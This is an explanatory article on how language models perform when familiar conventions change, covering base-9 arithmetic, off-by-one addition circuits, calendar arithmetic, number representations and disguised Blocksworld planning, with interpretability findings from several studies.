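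There is good evidence that people make more mistakes when a rule is more complicated, even if they know exactly what it is. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) uses the economist Ryan Oprea's tasks, in which people carry out a stated rule for 20 steps. More complex rules led to more mistakes, both in Oprea's experiment and in the new study's pilot sessions. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main reason. Oprea found that failures on the hardest rules often came late in the task, and that people spent longer on the tasks they failed than on those they completed correctly. None of these rules altered a familiar convention, but the results show why a lower score doesn't by itself prove that a person, or a model, hasn't understood a rule.

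Few controlled studies have tested people on altered tasks. The studies of letter-string analogies and altered riddles did, but most people in the riddle study had no memorised answer to resist. None of the studies described here gave people the base-9 sums, the ThonPy programs or the altered maps, so we don't know how large the gap would be for people on the tasks where it was largest for models.

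Song and colleagues describe a "content effect" in language models, which reason worse about abstract or unfamiliar subjects, and list it among the biases that models share with people. So people may well reason worse from premises they find absurd. If they do, GPT-4's drop on the rewritten logic problems is no evidence that it lacks something people have.

A model's equivalent of time is the amount of text it can write before it answers. Wu and colleagues accept that their tests may not have let the models write enough, though a sizeable gap remained when they added solved examples to the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview behaved more like the patient human Wu and colleagues have in mind. McCoy and colleagues found that it could match its usual accuracy on a rare cipher by reasoning for longer, just as a competent person who is out of practice would be slower but no less accurate. We can't infer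 that GPT-4 had the same hidden competence, because o1-preview had additional training.

Wu and colleagues add that imitating people need not be the goal for language models. Human results still help show how hard an altered task is for someone who definitely understands the rule. But they don't show how hard it is for a model, since some things people find trivial, such as picking out the second letter of a word, are awkward for a system that reads text in chunks.

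### Isn't this just the usual gap between training and test data?

Machine-learning systems normally do better on data like their training data. Models see the default version of a task most often, so they might be expected to do best on it. Wu and colleagues agree that their results parallel this gap. But they argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and use it under new conditions, much as physicists can use mathematics to work out what would happen in a universe unlike ours. The models they tested fell well short of this ideal.

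A model can do well on new problems under familiar rules and still do much worse when the rules change. What GPT-4 had learned about addition carried over to new four-digit numbers in base 10 but much less well to other bases, and an ordinary test with new base-10 sums would have missed this. The automata study changed the problems but kept the rules of automata, so it measured something closer to the usual gap between training and test data.

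Anyone who says that models do worse on altered tasks because they have had less practice has given up the claim that the tasks are just harder, and agrees with Wu and colleagues about the cause. The remaining objection is that the result is unsurprising. That may be so, but people often assume from high scores on familiar tests that a model has a general skill, and a predictable failure is still a reason not to assume it.

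### What would a convincing test look like?

The altered version of the task should be no harder than the usual one. Researchers should check that the model has understood the change. They should also count how often each version occurs in text, since a convention that seems strange to them may be common in training data. Comparing the model's wrong answers with the answers the usual convention would give can show whether the model is still applying that convention or making some other mistake. Researchers should also give the same questions to people who know the usual version well and have plenty of time.

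No test described so far meets all of these conditions:

| Test | Equally hard? | Comprehension check? | Frequency counted? | Wrong answers examined? | People tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in other bases | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Swapped compass directions | Yes, between the two swaps | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shift ciphers | Nearly, for neighbouring shifts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
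| Shuffled alphabets | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finite automata | No | Definitions only | No | Yes | No |

Shift ciphers may be the best tasks for such a test. Prabhakar and colleagues chose them because the number of steps a cipher needs is largely unrelated to how often it appears in text. Rot-13 takes one more step per letter than its rare neighbours, rot-12 and rot-14, so if a model does better on rot-13, the reason can't be that the task is easier. The web-text counts by McCoy and colleagues measure frequency, although they are only a proxy for any particular model's training data.

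The missing checks would be easy to add. Researchers could ask the model to decode a single letter under each shift, to check that it can follow the instruction. They could test whether its wrong answers on rot-12 are the ones rot-13 would have produced. They could also give the same strings, with no time limit, to people who regularly use rot-13. If those people were equally accurate on all three ciphers and the model was accurate only on rot-13, task difficulty would be a very poor explanation for the model's errors.

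## What happens inside a model when a convention changes?

If a model's wrong answers match those the usual convention would give, it is probably still following that convention, but the match doesn't show where in the calculation this happens. Researchers can look for the place directly in models whose internal workings they can inspect. Two recent studies did this with tasks that closely resemble arithmetic in another base. In both, the model first adds in base 10 and then corrects the result, and many of its mistakes come from the correction.

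### Attention heads, neurons and patching

Both studies examine transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. At first, each list describes only its own token. A series of layers then adds information to the lists, one layer at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token.

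Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, then copies information mostly from the tokens with high weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" those tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns in the token's list and adds to that list.

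Researchers use activation patching to find out which components produce an answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and save its internal activity. They then rerun one prompt, replacing one component's activity with its saved activity from the other. If the answer changes, that component was carrying information about the difference. In a related method, ablation, researchers remove a component's normal contribution and see what the model can no longer do.

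### Learning that 3+3=7

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses patching to study off-by-one addition, in which every answer is one too high. The prompt contains examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then the problem 3+3, without stating the rule. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7, and one that sticks to ordinary addition answers 6.

All six models tested could do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples and numbers up to 999. The models couldn't succeed by copying, because the right answer never appeared among the answers in the examples.

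The researchers then looked inside Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, using single-digit numbers. They compared its activity on the off-by-one examples with its activity on ordinary ones (1+1=2 and 2+2=4). Let $D$ be the model's score for the answer 6 minus its score for 7. Apart from a minus sign, they measured the effect of patching a head as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}{D_{\text{ordinary}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}$$

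An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it fully restored the model's preference for 6. One head in layer 39 had an effect of 27% by itself.

Ye and colleagues singled out 18 of Gemma-2 9B's 672 attention heads and sorted them into three groups, mostly by which tokens they attend to.

| Group | Heads | Layers | What they attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29 to 38 | The equals sign just before each example's answer | Record that the answer was not the expected one |
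| Function induction heads | 6 | 25 to 39 | The examples' answers, from the final equals sign | Bring "+1" to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40 and 41 (the last two) | Mainly the current token | Settle on a final answer |

On this account, the model answers 3+3 in four steps:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the earlier layers work out the ordinary answer, 2, and the model expects it to come next.
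2. The next token is 3 instead. There, the previous-token heads look back at the equals sign, which brings the expected answer together with the actual one, and record the difference.
3. At the final equals sign, the earlier layers work out 6 for 3+3. The function induction heads look back at the examples' answers, pick up the recorded difference and push the result up by one.
4. The consolidation heads weigh 6 against 7.

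The researchers named the second group after induction heads, which earlier work had found in many language models. Induction heads help a model repeat a sequence. If "Llama 0" appears early in a text, they make "0" more likely after the next "Llama". The heads in the second group seem to carry over an operation, "add one", instead of a particular token.

### What the six heads do

To test this account, Ye and colleagues replaced the output of the six function induction heads with what the same heads produced on ordinary examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the output of six randomly chosen heads had little effect. Setting the six function induction heads' output to zero also made the model return to ordinary addition, so the ordinary answer did not depend on the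 replacement outputs.

The six heads are therefore necessary for the new rule but not for addition. Without them, the model adds correctly under the usual convention, as if the examples had shown ordinary addition.

The researchers tested nine heads, including three weaker ones, by inserting each head's output into a much simpler prompt, "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. One head made the next number up more likely, another did the same for all higher digits, and others made the original number or the one below it less likely. No single head added one, but the combined effect of all nine was to do so.

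The account has gaps. When the researchers kept only the 18 heads and knocked out the rest, they recovered 78% of the shift in $D$ from ordinary to off-by-one addition. But $D$ was still 0.56, slightly in favour of 6, so the preferred answer didn't change. One of the six function induction heads is in layer 25, before any of the listed previous-token heads, so it can't be getting its information from them. The consolidation heads are also puzzling, because their combined effect in the simpler prompt worked against the "+1". The researchers left the MLPs, which also affected the answer, for future work.

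Ye and colleagues found much the same mechanism in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2, which got only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two than adding one. A weak model may therefore have a badly adjusted version of the mechanism rather than none.

Training on both kinds of sum was not enough to produce this mechanism. The researchers trained a very small transformer on a mixture of ordinary and off-by-one addition, with examples in each prompt showing which kind was wanted. It got 54% of the ordinary sums and 42% of the off-by-one sums right, about what we would expect if it had learned both answers but couldn't tell from the examples which one to give. Another small model, trained on ordinary and off-by-two sums, got 76% right on off-by-one sums it had never seen, apparently by giving an answer halfway between the two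 it had learned. Gemma presumably developed its mechanism because its training text contained many kinds of pattern to pick up from context, but the study didn't test this.

### Letters, ciphers and other shifts

To test whether these six heads were used for more than off-by-one sums, Ye and colleagues ablated them during other tasks that Gemma had to learn from examples. In one, the answer to every multiple-choice question shifted by one letter, so that A became B. In another, the model had to encode single letters with a shift cipher.

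Without the six heads, accuracy fell substantially in both tasks, and the model gave the unshifted answer more often. It still got 12% of the multiple-choice questions and 36% of the rot-2 letters right. When the researchers also removed the three weaker heads, accuracy fell to about zero on both tasks. These three heads may deal with letters more than numbers.

A mechanism that Gemma uses for sums, ciphers and exam questions is not tied to one familiar task, which counts against the idea that models can only recite. But Gemma did reasonably well on the cipher only for shifts of 1, 2, 3 and 13 places forward and 1 or 2 places back. Ease may explain its success with the small shifts but not with rot-13, which is the largest shift there is. Gemma's success with rot-13 fits the finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 could decode the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and almost no others.

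The same two-stage pattern may explain how models follow examples with wrong labels. In a 2023 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, models reached the true label in early layers and switched to the wrong one in later layers. Halawi and colleagues identified heads that copied the false labels, and removing such heads could make a model more truthful. Ye and colleagues warn that removing them could also do damage, because the heads found in their own study help with ciphers and base-8 sums.

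### Base 8 as base 10 with a correction

Heads that shift an answer can help with base-8 addition because the base-8 answer differs from the base-10 answer by a simple amount. When a column carries in base 8, we subtract eight instead of ten, so the result in that column is two higher. For example, 25+16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8.

This works for any base $b$ below ten. Suppose we read both answers as ordinary decimal numbers, and let $c_i$ be 1 if column $i$ carries in base $b$ and 0 if it doesn't, counting columns from 0 on the right. Then

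$$\text{base-}b\text{ answer} = \text{base-10 answer} + \sum_i (10-b)\,10^i\,c_i$$

For 27+62 in base 9, both columns carry, so we add 1 and 10 to the base-10 sum, 89, and get 100. Off-by-one addition is the correct rule for base-9 sums in which only the right-hand column carries. A model could therefore add correctly in base 9 by adding in base 10 and correcting the result, provided it detected when a correction was needed.

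Gemma mostly didn't. The researchers gave it 32 solved base-8 sums in each prompt, without mentioning the base, and then a new sum in which only the right-hand column could carry. They tested 100 prompts for each of three cases.

| Right-hand column adds up to | Correct change | Example | Correct (%) | Left as the base-10 answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | None | 60+16=76 | 93 | 93 |
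| 8 or 9 | Add 2, which changes both digits | 13+35: 48 becomes 50 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | Add 2, which changes the last digit | 25+16: 41 becomes 43 | 14 | 83 |

Gemma usually gave the base-10 answer, whether or not it was right. It also changed 7% of the answers that needed no correction. When the researchers ablated the six heads, the model gave the base-10 answer to all 300 sums, so even its few successful corrections depended on those heads. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma can learn from examples to add two, but struggles to learn when to do so.

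An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of this. There are 64 ways to pair two base-8 digits, and 36 of them add up to 7 or less, which gives the same answer in base 8 and base 10. If all pairs were equally common, a model that always added in base 10 would get 56% right. Gemma's results in the three cases would combine to about 59%, which could look like partial success at base 8. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping sums with the same answer in both bases. With that filter, Gemma would score about 15%.

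Gemma's base-8 method is therefore a shortcut built on its base-10 method. The shortcut can work in principle, but Gemma applies it unreliably. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 failed at base 9 for the same reason. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 the base and listed its digits, whereas Gemma had to infer both from examples, and a model might work differently when the rule is stated.

### August plus six is 14

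Even ordinary calendar questions need a similar correction. Months start again after the twelfth, so six months after August is February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. The model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer ran past the end of the cycle.

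| Questions about | Answer within the cycle (%) | Answer past the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100 | 55.0 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 64.9 |
| Hours | 100 | 60.6 |

Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January. If the model answered by moving around this circle, for example six places from August, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. The model did much worse on questions like the first, which suggests that it doesn't answer this way.

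Feucht and colleagues used patching to find out what the model does instead. They first searched for the small part of the model's activity that carries the month and the part that carries the interval. For example, they took the activity representing "October" in one question and put it into "two months after April". If they had found the right part, the model should now answer December, two months after October. This worked in over 90% of tests when they made the change just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. It mostly stopped working just after that MLP, where they could instead change the answer as a whole. The model therefore seems to combine the month and the interval at that point. The circle of months doesn't appear at that token until at least layer 22, so the model can't be using it to combine them.

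The researchers next tested whether the model represents the combined result as a month or a number. When they copied this result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). Copying from a question whose sum was 3 led to a different number than copying from one whose sum was 15, although the answer to both questions is March. The copied results never made the model answer with a month.

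Patching also worked in the other direction. When the researchers copied the result of 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. So the model first treats August as 8 and adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February only in later layers.

### Where the wrong months come from

This method can also locate the source of a mistake. For example, to find the month twenty months after October, a model can add 20 to 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to 6, which is June. If the model gives the wrong month, it may have added incorrectly, or it may have reached 30 and failed to convert it.

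Feucht and colleagues took month questions the model had answered wrongly and copied the result at layer 18 into addition problems. The model gave the correct sum in 63% of these tests, so in those cases it had done the original addition correctly and went wrong when converting the sum to a month.

The addition may still have been right in the other 37%, because the patch sometimes fails even when the model's own answer is right. Across all month questions, including those the model got right, the patch produced the expected sum in just over 60% of cases. (The researchers also accepted answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, which the patch sometimes produced.) So there is no sign that the model adds less accurately on the questions it gets wrong, and most of its mistakes may come from the conversion.

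The conversion also seems to be less general than the addition. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on direct remainder questions, such as (8+6) mod 12, than on calendar questions over the same range. We would expect a model with a general method for wrapping round at any number to use it in both cases, so Llama probably learned something more specific to calendars and clocks. This is a guess based on the scores, because Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works.

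The model uses one addition mechanism for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This mechanism always adds on the usual scale, and a separate step has to fit the result to a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. On an altered version of a task, the model can add correctly and still fail at this second step.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Why does the scale look like base 10, if the model is only adding small numbers? The evidence comes from how it represents them. We can picture a set of dials that turn at different speeds. One turns once every ten numbers, so 4, 14 and 24 all have the same position on it. Another turns once every two numbers and distinguishes odd from even. The position of a number $n$ on a dial with period $T$ is

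$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Together, the dials identify a number precisely, but no single dial is enough. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the dial with period 10. They have different positions on the dial with period 100, but 14 and 15 are very close together there.

When Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition, the clearest dials have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all fit with counting in tens. Feucht and colleagues found base-10 dials in calendar questions too, where periods of 12, 7 and 24 would have been more natural. They could also change the dials' settings directly. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the dials to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Changes like this generally worked, even though the researchers had located the dials using only plain addition. But they had to make the signal ten times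 stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use something else.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP, do most of the layer's computation for these sums. Each belongs to a group that handles one dial. One neuron responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", because its dial does not distinguish 6 from 16 or 7 from 17. When the researchers ablated all 28, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead ablated all the other neurons in that layer's MLP, it fell only to 86%. Ablating only the two neurons that track whether a number is odd or even made the model more likely to give an answer that was off by one.

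The results for weekdays are less consistent. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but the dial experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They are more confident that it uses the same neurons, because accuracy on weekday questions also depends on them.

### Would another base give a model different dials?

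Networks might use dials with periods of 2, 5 and 10 because these are a natural way to store numbers, or because people write numbers in base 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch only on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16.

The researchers then checked which remainders a simple classifier, called a probe, could read from the models' representations of numbers. In base 10, probes could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could do the same for 3, 5 and 15. The researchers explain this by the factors of each base. Knowing a number's remainders for 2 and 5 is enough to work out its last digit in base 10, and 3 and 5 do the same job in base 15. Sixteen can't be split this way because its only prime factor is 2, and the probes did no better than chance on the base-16 models.

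A model's internal number system therefore depends on the base used in its training data, which for language models is overwhelmingly base 10. Fu and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on ordinary web text and probed it for remainders after division by different numbers. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), it scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for 10, but close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9.

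This matters for a model that tries to answer base-9 questions by way of base 10, because the last digit of a number in base 9 is its remainder after division by 9. The base-10 last digit is easy to read from this model's representation of a number, while the base-9 last digit would have to be calculated, so the usual convention has an advantage before any calculation begins. The probes looked only at the numbers as they enter the model, though, and later layers might do this calculation well enough.

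### Can we trust the probes?

A periodic pattern in a model's representations of numbers doesn't prove that the model can use it. Fu and colleagues found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network, showed the period-10 pattern more strongly than a transformer trained on the same text, yet probes could not recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the LSTM's representations. Numbers with different last digits had different representations on average, but those sharing a last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups overlapped.

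Probes can also mislead in the opposite way, by succeeding when the model has learned nothing. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained small transformers on numbers written one digit at a time in base 8. A probe could read the remainder after division by 8 perfectly, but it could do the same with an untrained network. The remainder is the last digit of the input, so the probe only had to find that digit.

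This objection doesn't apply to the web-text model, which receives each number up to 999 as a single token with no visible digits. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a randomly drawn one, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The objection is also weak against patching and ablation experiments, which change the model's answers instead of just reading its activity. The case for shared base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B rests mainly on those experiments.

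### Are some bases harder for a network with no habits?

The small transformers also help show whether unfamiliar bases are harder in themselves, because they start with no bias toward base 10. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained them in six bases on one rule, which halves an even number and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. She measured how many different training numbers each model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new numbers.

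| Base | Training numbers needed (two runs) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

The three easier bases are all multiples of 3. When a number is tripled in those bases, the carry out of each column depends only on that column's digit, so the model never has to follow a carry across several columns. In base 8, tripling a 2 gives 6, and that column carries only if it receives a carry of 2. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted this order of difficulty before training the models. When she changed the rule to $5n+1$, multiples of 5 became the easy bases.

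A base can therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity, but which base is harder depends on the operation. Her experiments didn't include adding two numbers, but the same reasoning applies. An incoming carry affects whether a column produces a carry only when the column's two digits add up to one less than the base, which is 9 in base 10 and 8 in base 9. This is true of one in ten pairs of digits in base 10 and one in nine in base 9. The difference is tiny, so carrying alone gives us no reason to expect a model without habits to find base 9 much harder. The obvious explanation for GPT-4's 60-point gap between the two bases is its far greater experience with base 10.

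### From small models to frontier models

Patching requires full access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of most frontier models don't give to outsiders. Most of the detailed results above come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Feucht and colleagues say that their mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

Larger models seem to represent numbers in some of the same ways. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models from three families and found that their number representations relied on the same set of frequencies, or dial speeds. But models that store numbers in the same way can use them differently,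 so a larger model might have the same base-10 dials as Gemma and still be much better at deciding when a base-8 sum needs a correction.

The prompts in these studies are also unusually tidy. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial maths prompts worked well on other artificial prompts but poorly on numbers in everyday text, while probes trained on everyday text worked on both. Similarly, a mechanism found with "3+3=" may be only part of how a model handles a word problem.

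The biggest difference from reasoning models is probably that Gemma and Llama had to answer immediately, so the whole calculation, including any correction, had to fit into one pass through the layers. A reasoning model can write down 7+2, note that nine means a carry in base 9, and use that written result in the next column. Each pass then has to compute much less, and a condition that Gemma failed to pick up from examples can become an explicit step. The circuits in small models are still relevant to each of those short steps, but we can't use them to determine how often the full written procedure succeeds.

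They do provide a specific prediction to test in larger open models. If a model adds in base 10 and then corrects the result, its middle layers should contain 89 when it answers 27+62 in base 9 without writing any steps. Researchers could copy that activity into an ordinary addition problem, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. If the model then answered 89, it would be using the base-10 route for the base-9 question, even if it had answered that question with 100.

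## What narrows the gap?

GPT-4 got 88.4% of new base-9 sums right when its prompt included sixteen solved ones, compared with 38.6% when the prompt only stated the base. Wu and colleagues tried solved examples in all five bases, using two-digit sums with the working written out. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Solved examples | Base 8 (%) | Base 9 (%) | Base 10 (%) | Base 11 (%) | Base 16 (%) |
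|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Sixteen examples cut the gap between bases 9 and 10 from about 60 points to about 12, but later examples helped less. The second example added 19 points in base 9, while the last eight together added fewer than three. Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap, though they accept that nobody can rule out a better prompt.

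In base 8, a single example was enough. It had only two columns, so it can't have taught GPT-4 to add in base 8. GPT-4 must already have been able to do most of the digit sums, and the example must have helped by showing a reliable way to set out the working. In base 9, some of the improvement may have come from looking up digit sums in the prompt, since sixteen examples can show up to 32 of the 45 possible digit pairs, ignoring order. The base-9 improvement is therefore weaker evidence of a general procedure.

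One example made GPT-4 much worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because these bases use letters as digits. A single example may not contain any letters, as with 25+68=92 in base 11.

The gap might also return with longer numbers. If GPT-4 got each column right as often in four-digit sums as in two-digit ones, its accuracy in base 9 would fall from 88.4% to about 78% ($0.884^2$), while its accuracy in base 10 would stay above 99%. This is a rough estimate, because Wu and colleagues didn't test the examples on longer sums. None of the studies described here repeats the series on a 2026 model.

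### Does writing out the steps help?

The solved examples also showed GPT-4 how to write out its working, so they combined examples with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step prompting alone helped less, and it made GPT-4 worse in base 8. The table lists GPT-4's score on the usual version of each task, followed by its score on the altered version.

| Altered version | Without steps (%) | With steps (%) | Gap without / with steps (points) |
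|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 sums | 100 / 23.4 | 98.2 / 38.6 | 76.6 / 59.6 |
| Base-8 sums | 100 / 82.3 | 98.2 / 60.2 | 17.7 / 38.0 |
| SET with one rule inverted | 100 / 21 | 100 / 61 | 79 / 39 |
| Tunes in a new key | 48.2 / 20.4 | 64.3 / 44.9 | 27.8 / 19.4 |
| False premises | 93.8 / 74.1 | 98.8 / 82.7 | 19.7 / 16.1 |
| Unusual word orders (average) | 88 / 65.6 | 76 / 68.6 | 22.4 / 7.4 |
| Output of ThonPy programs | 58.4 / 18.6 | 73.5 / 24.8 | 39.8 / 48.7 |
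| Chess with pieces swapped | 73.8 / 50.0 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 23.8 / 34.2 |
| North and south swapped | 79 / 57 | 98 / 71 | 22 / 27 |

Writing out steps raised the score on the altered version of every task except base-8 addition. But on the last three tasks, it raised the score on the usual version even more, so the gap grew. On word order, the gap shrank by 15 points, but mostly because GPT-4 got worse at normal English.

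The biggest gain was in SET, probably because a model that writes out its reasoning can check the cards one feature at a time. Written steps help less if the model applies the wrong rule. A model tracing a ThonPy program can keep better track of variables by writing them down, but if it writes that `x[1]` is the second letter, it will carry that mistake through the rest of its working.

### A block-stacking problem in disguise

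Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length without being asked. Researchers have often tested them on Mystery Blocksworld, a classic planning problem reworded so that ordinary words have new meanings.

In the original problem, Blocksworld, a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange blocks on a table. It can't pick up a block that has another on top. The mystery version keeps these rules but renames the actions and the facts that describe the blocks. The names below come from a prompt in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models.

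| Ordinary meaning | Mystery name |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| Take a block off another | Feast |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| The block has nothing on top | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| One block is on another | Craves |

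The prompt gives the rules in the new words. For example, a model may "attack" a block only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true, and afterwards "pain" is true of that block and the other three are false. Suppose block A is on block B and we want B on A. The plan is to feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, and overcome B from A. A person could work this out from the rules, but would probably find it easier after realising the puzzle is about stacking blocks.

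*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on planning problems with disguised names, an idea adapted from an older problem by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. One disguise used misleading words, and the other used random strings of letters and numbers. GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned version found fewer correct plans with either disguise than with the ordinary names.

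The test has an unusually good control for difficulty. A classical planner is a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions and ignores what the names mean. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each version, in about a quarter of a second on average. The disguise therefore adds no steps to the plan. It may still make the problem harder for a person, because "attack" doesn't remind them of a rule the way "pick up" does.

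Before OpenAI's o1, the best language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no model solved more than a few percent of the mystery ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. It kept more than half its accuracy with the misleading words, but the gap was still 45 points.

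Random strings were harder for o1-preview than misleading words, which is surprising because random strings have no meaning to interfere with the task. The model may have seen the misleading words during training, since they had been published. Adding a solved example to the prompt didn't help, and o1-preview solved only about 41% of the problems with misleading words that way.

### Giving "attack" a new meaning

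In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on these puzzles. They first compared it with other models on 300 four-block puzzles. The table also shows the average length of each model's reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary names (%) | Mystery names (%) | Tokens, ordinary / mystery |
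|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 | 3,633 / 16,186 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 92 | 18 | 556 / 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 | 2,387 / 8,500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 40 | 2 | 760 / 1,142 |

QwQ kept 36% of its accuracy, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, kept 20%. The DeepSeek model kept only 10%, although it is a reasoning model and wrote more than twice as much as GPT-4.1 on the mystery puzzles. Long reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model can handle new names. Llama 3.3's gap of 38 points is smaller than QwQ's 61, but only because Llama solved so few of the ordinary puzzles.

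QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on which of 15 sets of names Kharlapenko and colleagues used. It did worst when the new names suggested another sensible activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the words had little to do with each other. This suggests that the words' usual meanings misled the model, and that losing the helpful names was only part of the problem.

Neutral labels avoid such misleading meanings. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses labels like "pred7" and "act3". But models may recognise the original puzzle more easily when the labels are neutral. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into ordinary actions, and then needed only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers think QwQ had seen some version of the disguised puzzle in training, so they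 left this set of names out of their main analysis.

To study the other sets, they recorded the model's internal activity whenever it mentioned an action, then subtracted the average for all four actions. This left the activity that distinguished each action, such as "attack", from the other three. Early in the reasoning, the activity for "attack" had little in common with the activity for the same action under other names, but the two became much more alike over about 7,000 tokens. The activity for "attack" also came to resemble the activity for "pick up" in ordinary puzzles.

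The model therefore seems to develop a temporary meaning for "attack" based on what the action does in the puzzle. This doesn't require special training in reasoning. When the researchers gave QwQ's written reasoning to the model QwQ was built from, that model's internal activity changed in much the same way. QwQ's advantage may be that it writes enough relevant text for the new meaning to develop. The change happens without any further training, as it does when Gemma uses its attention heads to pick up off-by-one addition.

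### Does the new meaning help?

A change that accompanies successful reasoning need not be what makes it succeed. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the model's late activity for each action from puzzles it had solved, and mixed it into the early reasoning on new puzzles:

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

Here $h$ is the model's early activity for the action and $v$ is the late activity. They then rescaled the result to the original size. If the late activity contains a better understanding of the action, this should give the model that understanding earlier.

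Accuracy rose by up to ten points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. Averaging $v$ over all the sets of names worked best, and it removes most traces of any one word. But adding random numbers in the first ten or so layers also helped, which the researchers think is because it disrupted the words' usual meanings. From about layer 20 on, the late activity helped more than random numbers did, so its content seems to have mattered there.

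In a second test, the researchers replaced the model's activity for each action with the shared version, averaged over all the names. The model did better when each action received its own shared version than when they shuffled the versions. In a third test, they subtracted the late activity instead of adding it, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than in a shuffled control, even with the best choice of layers.

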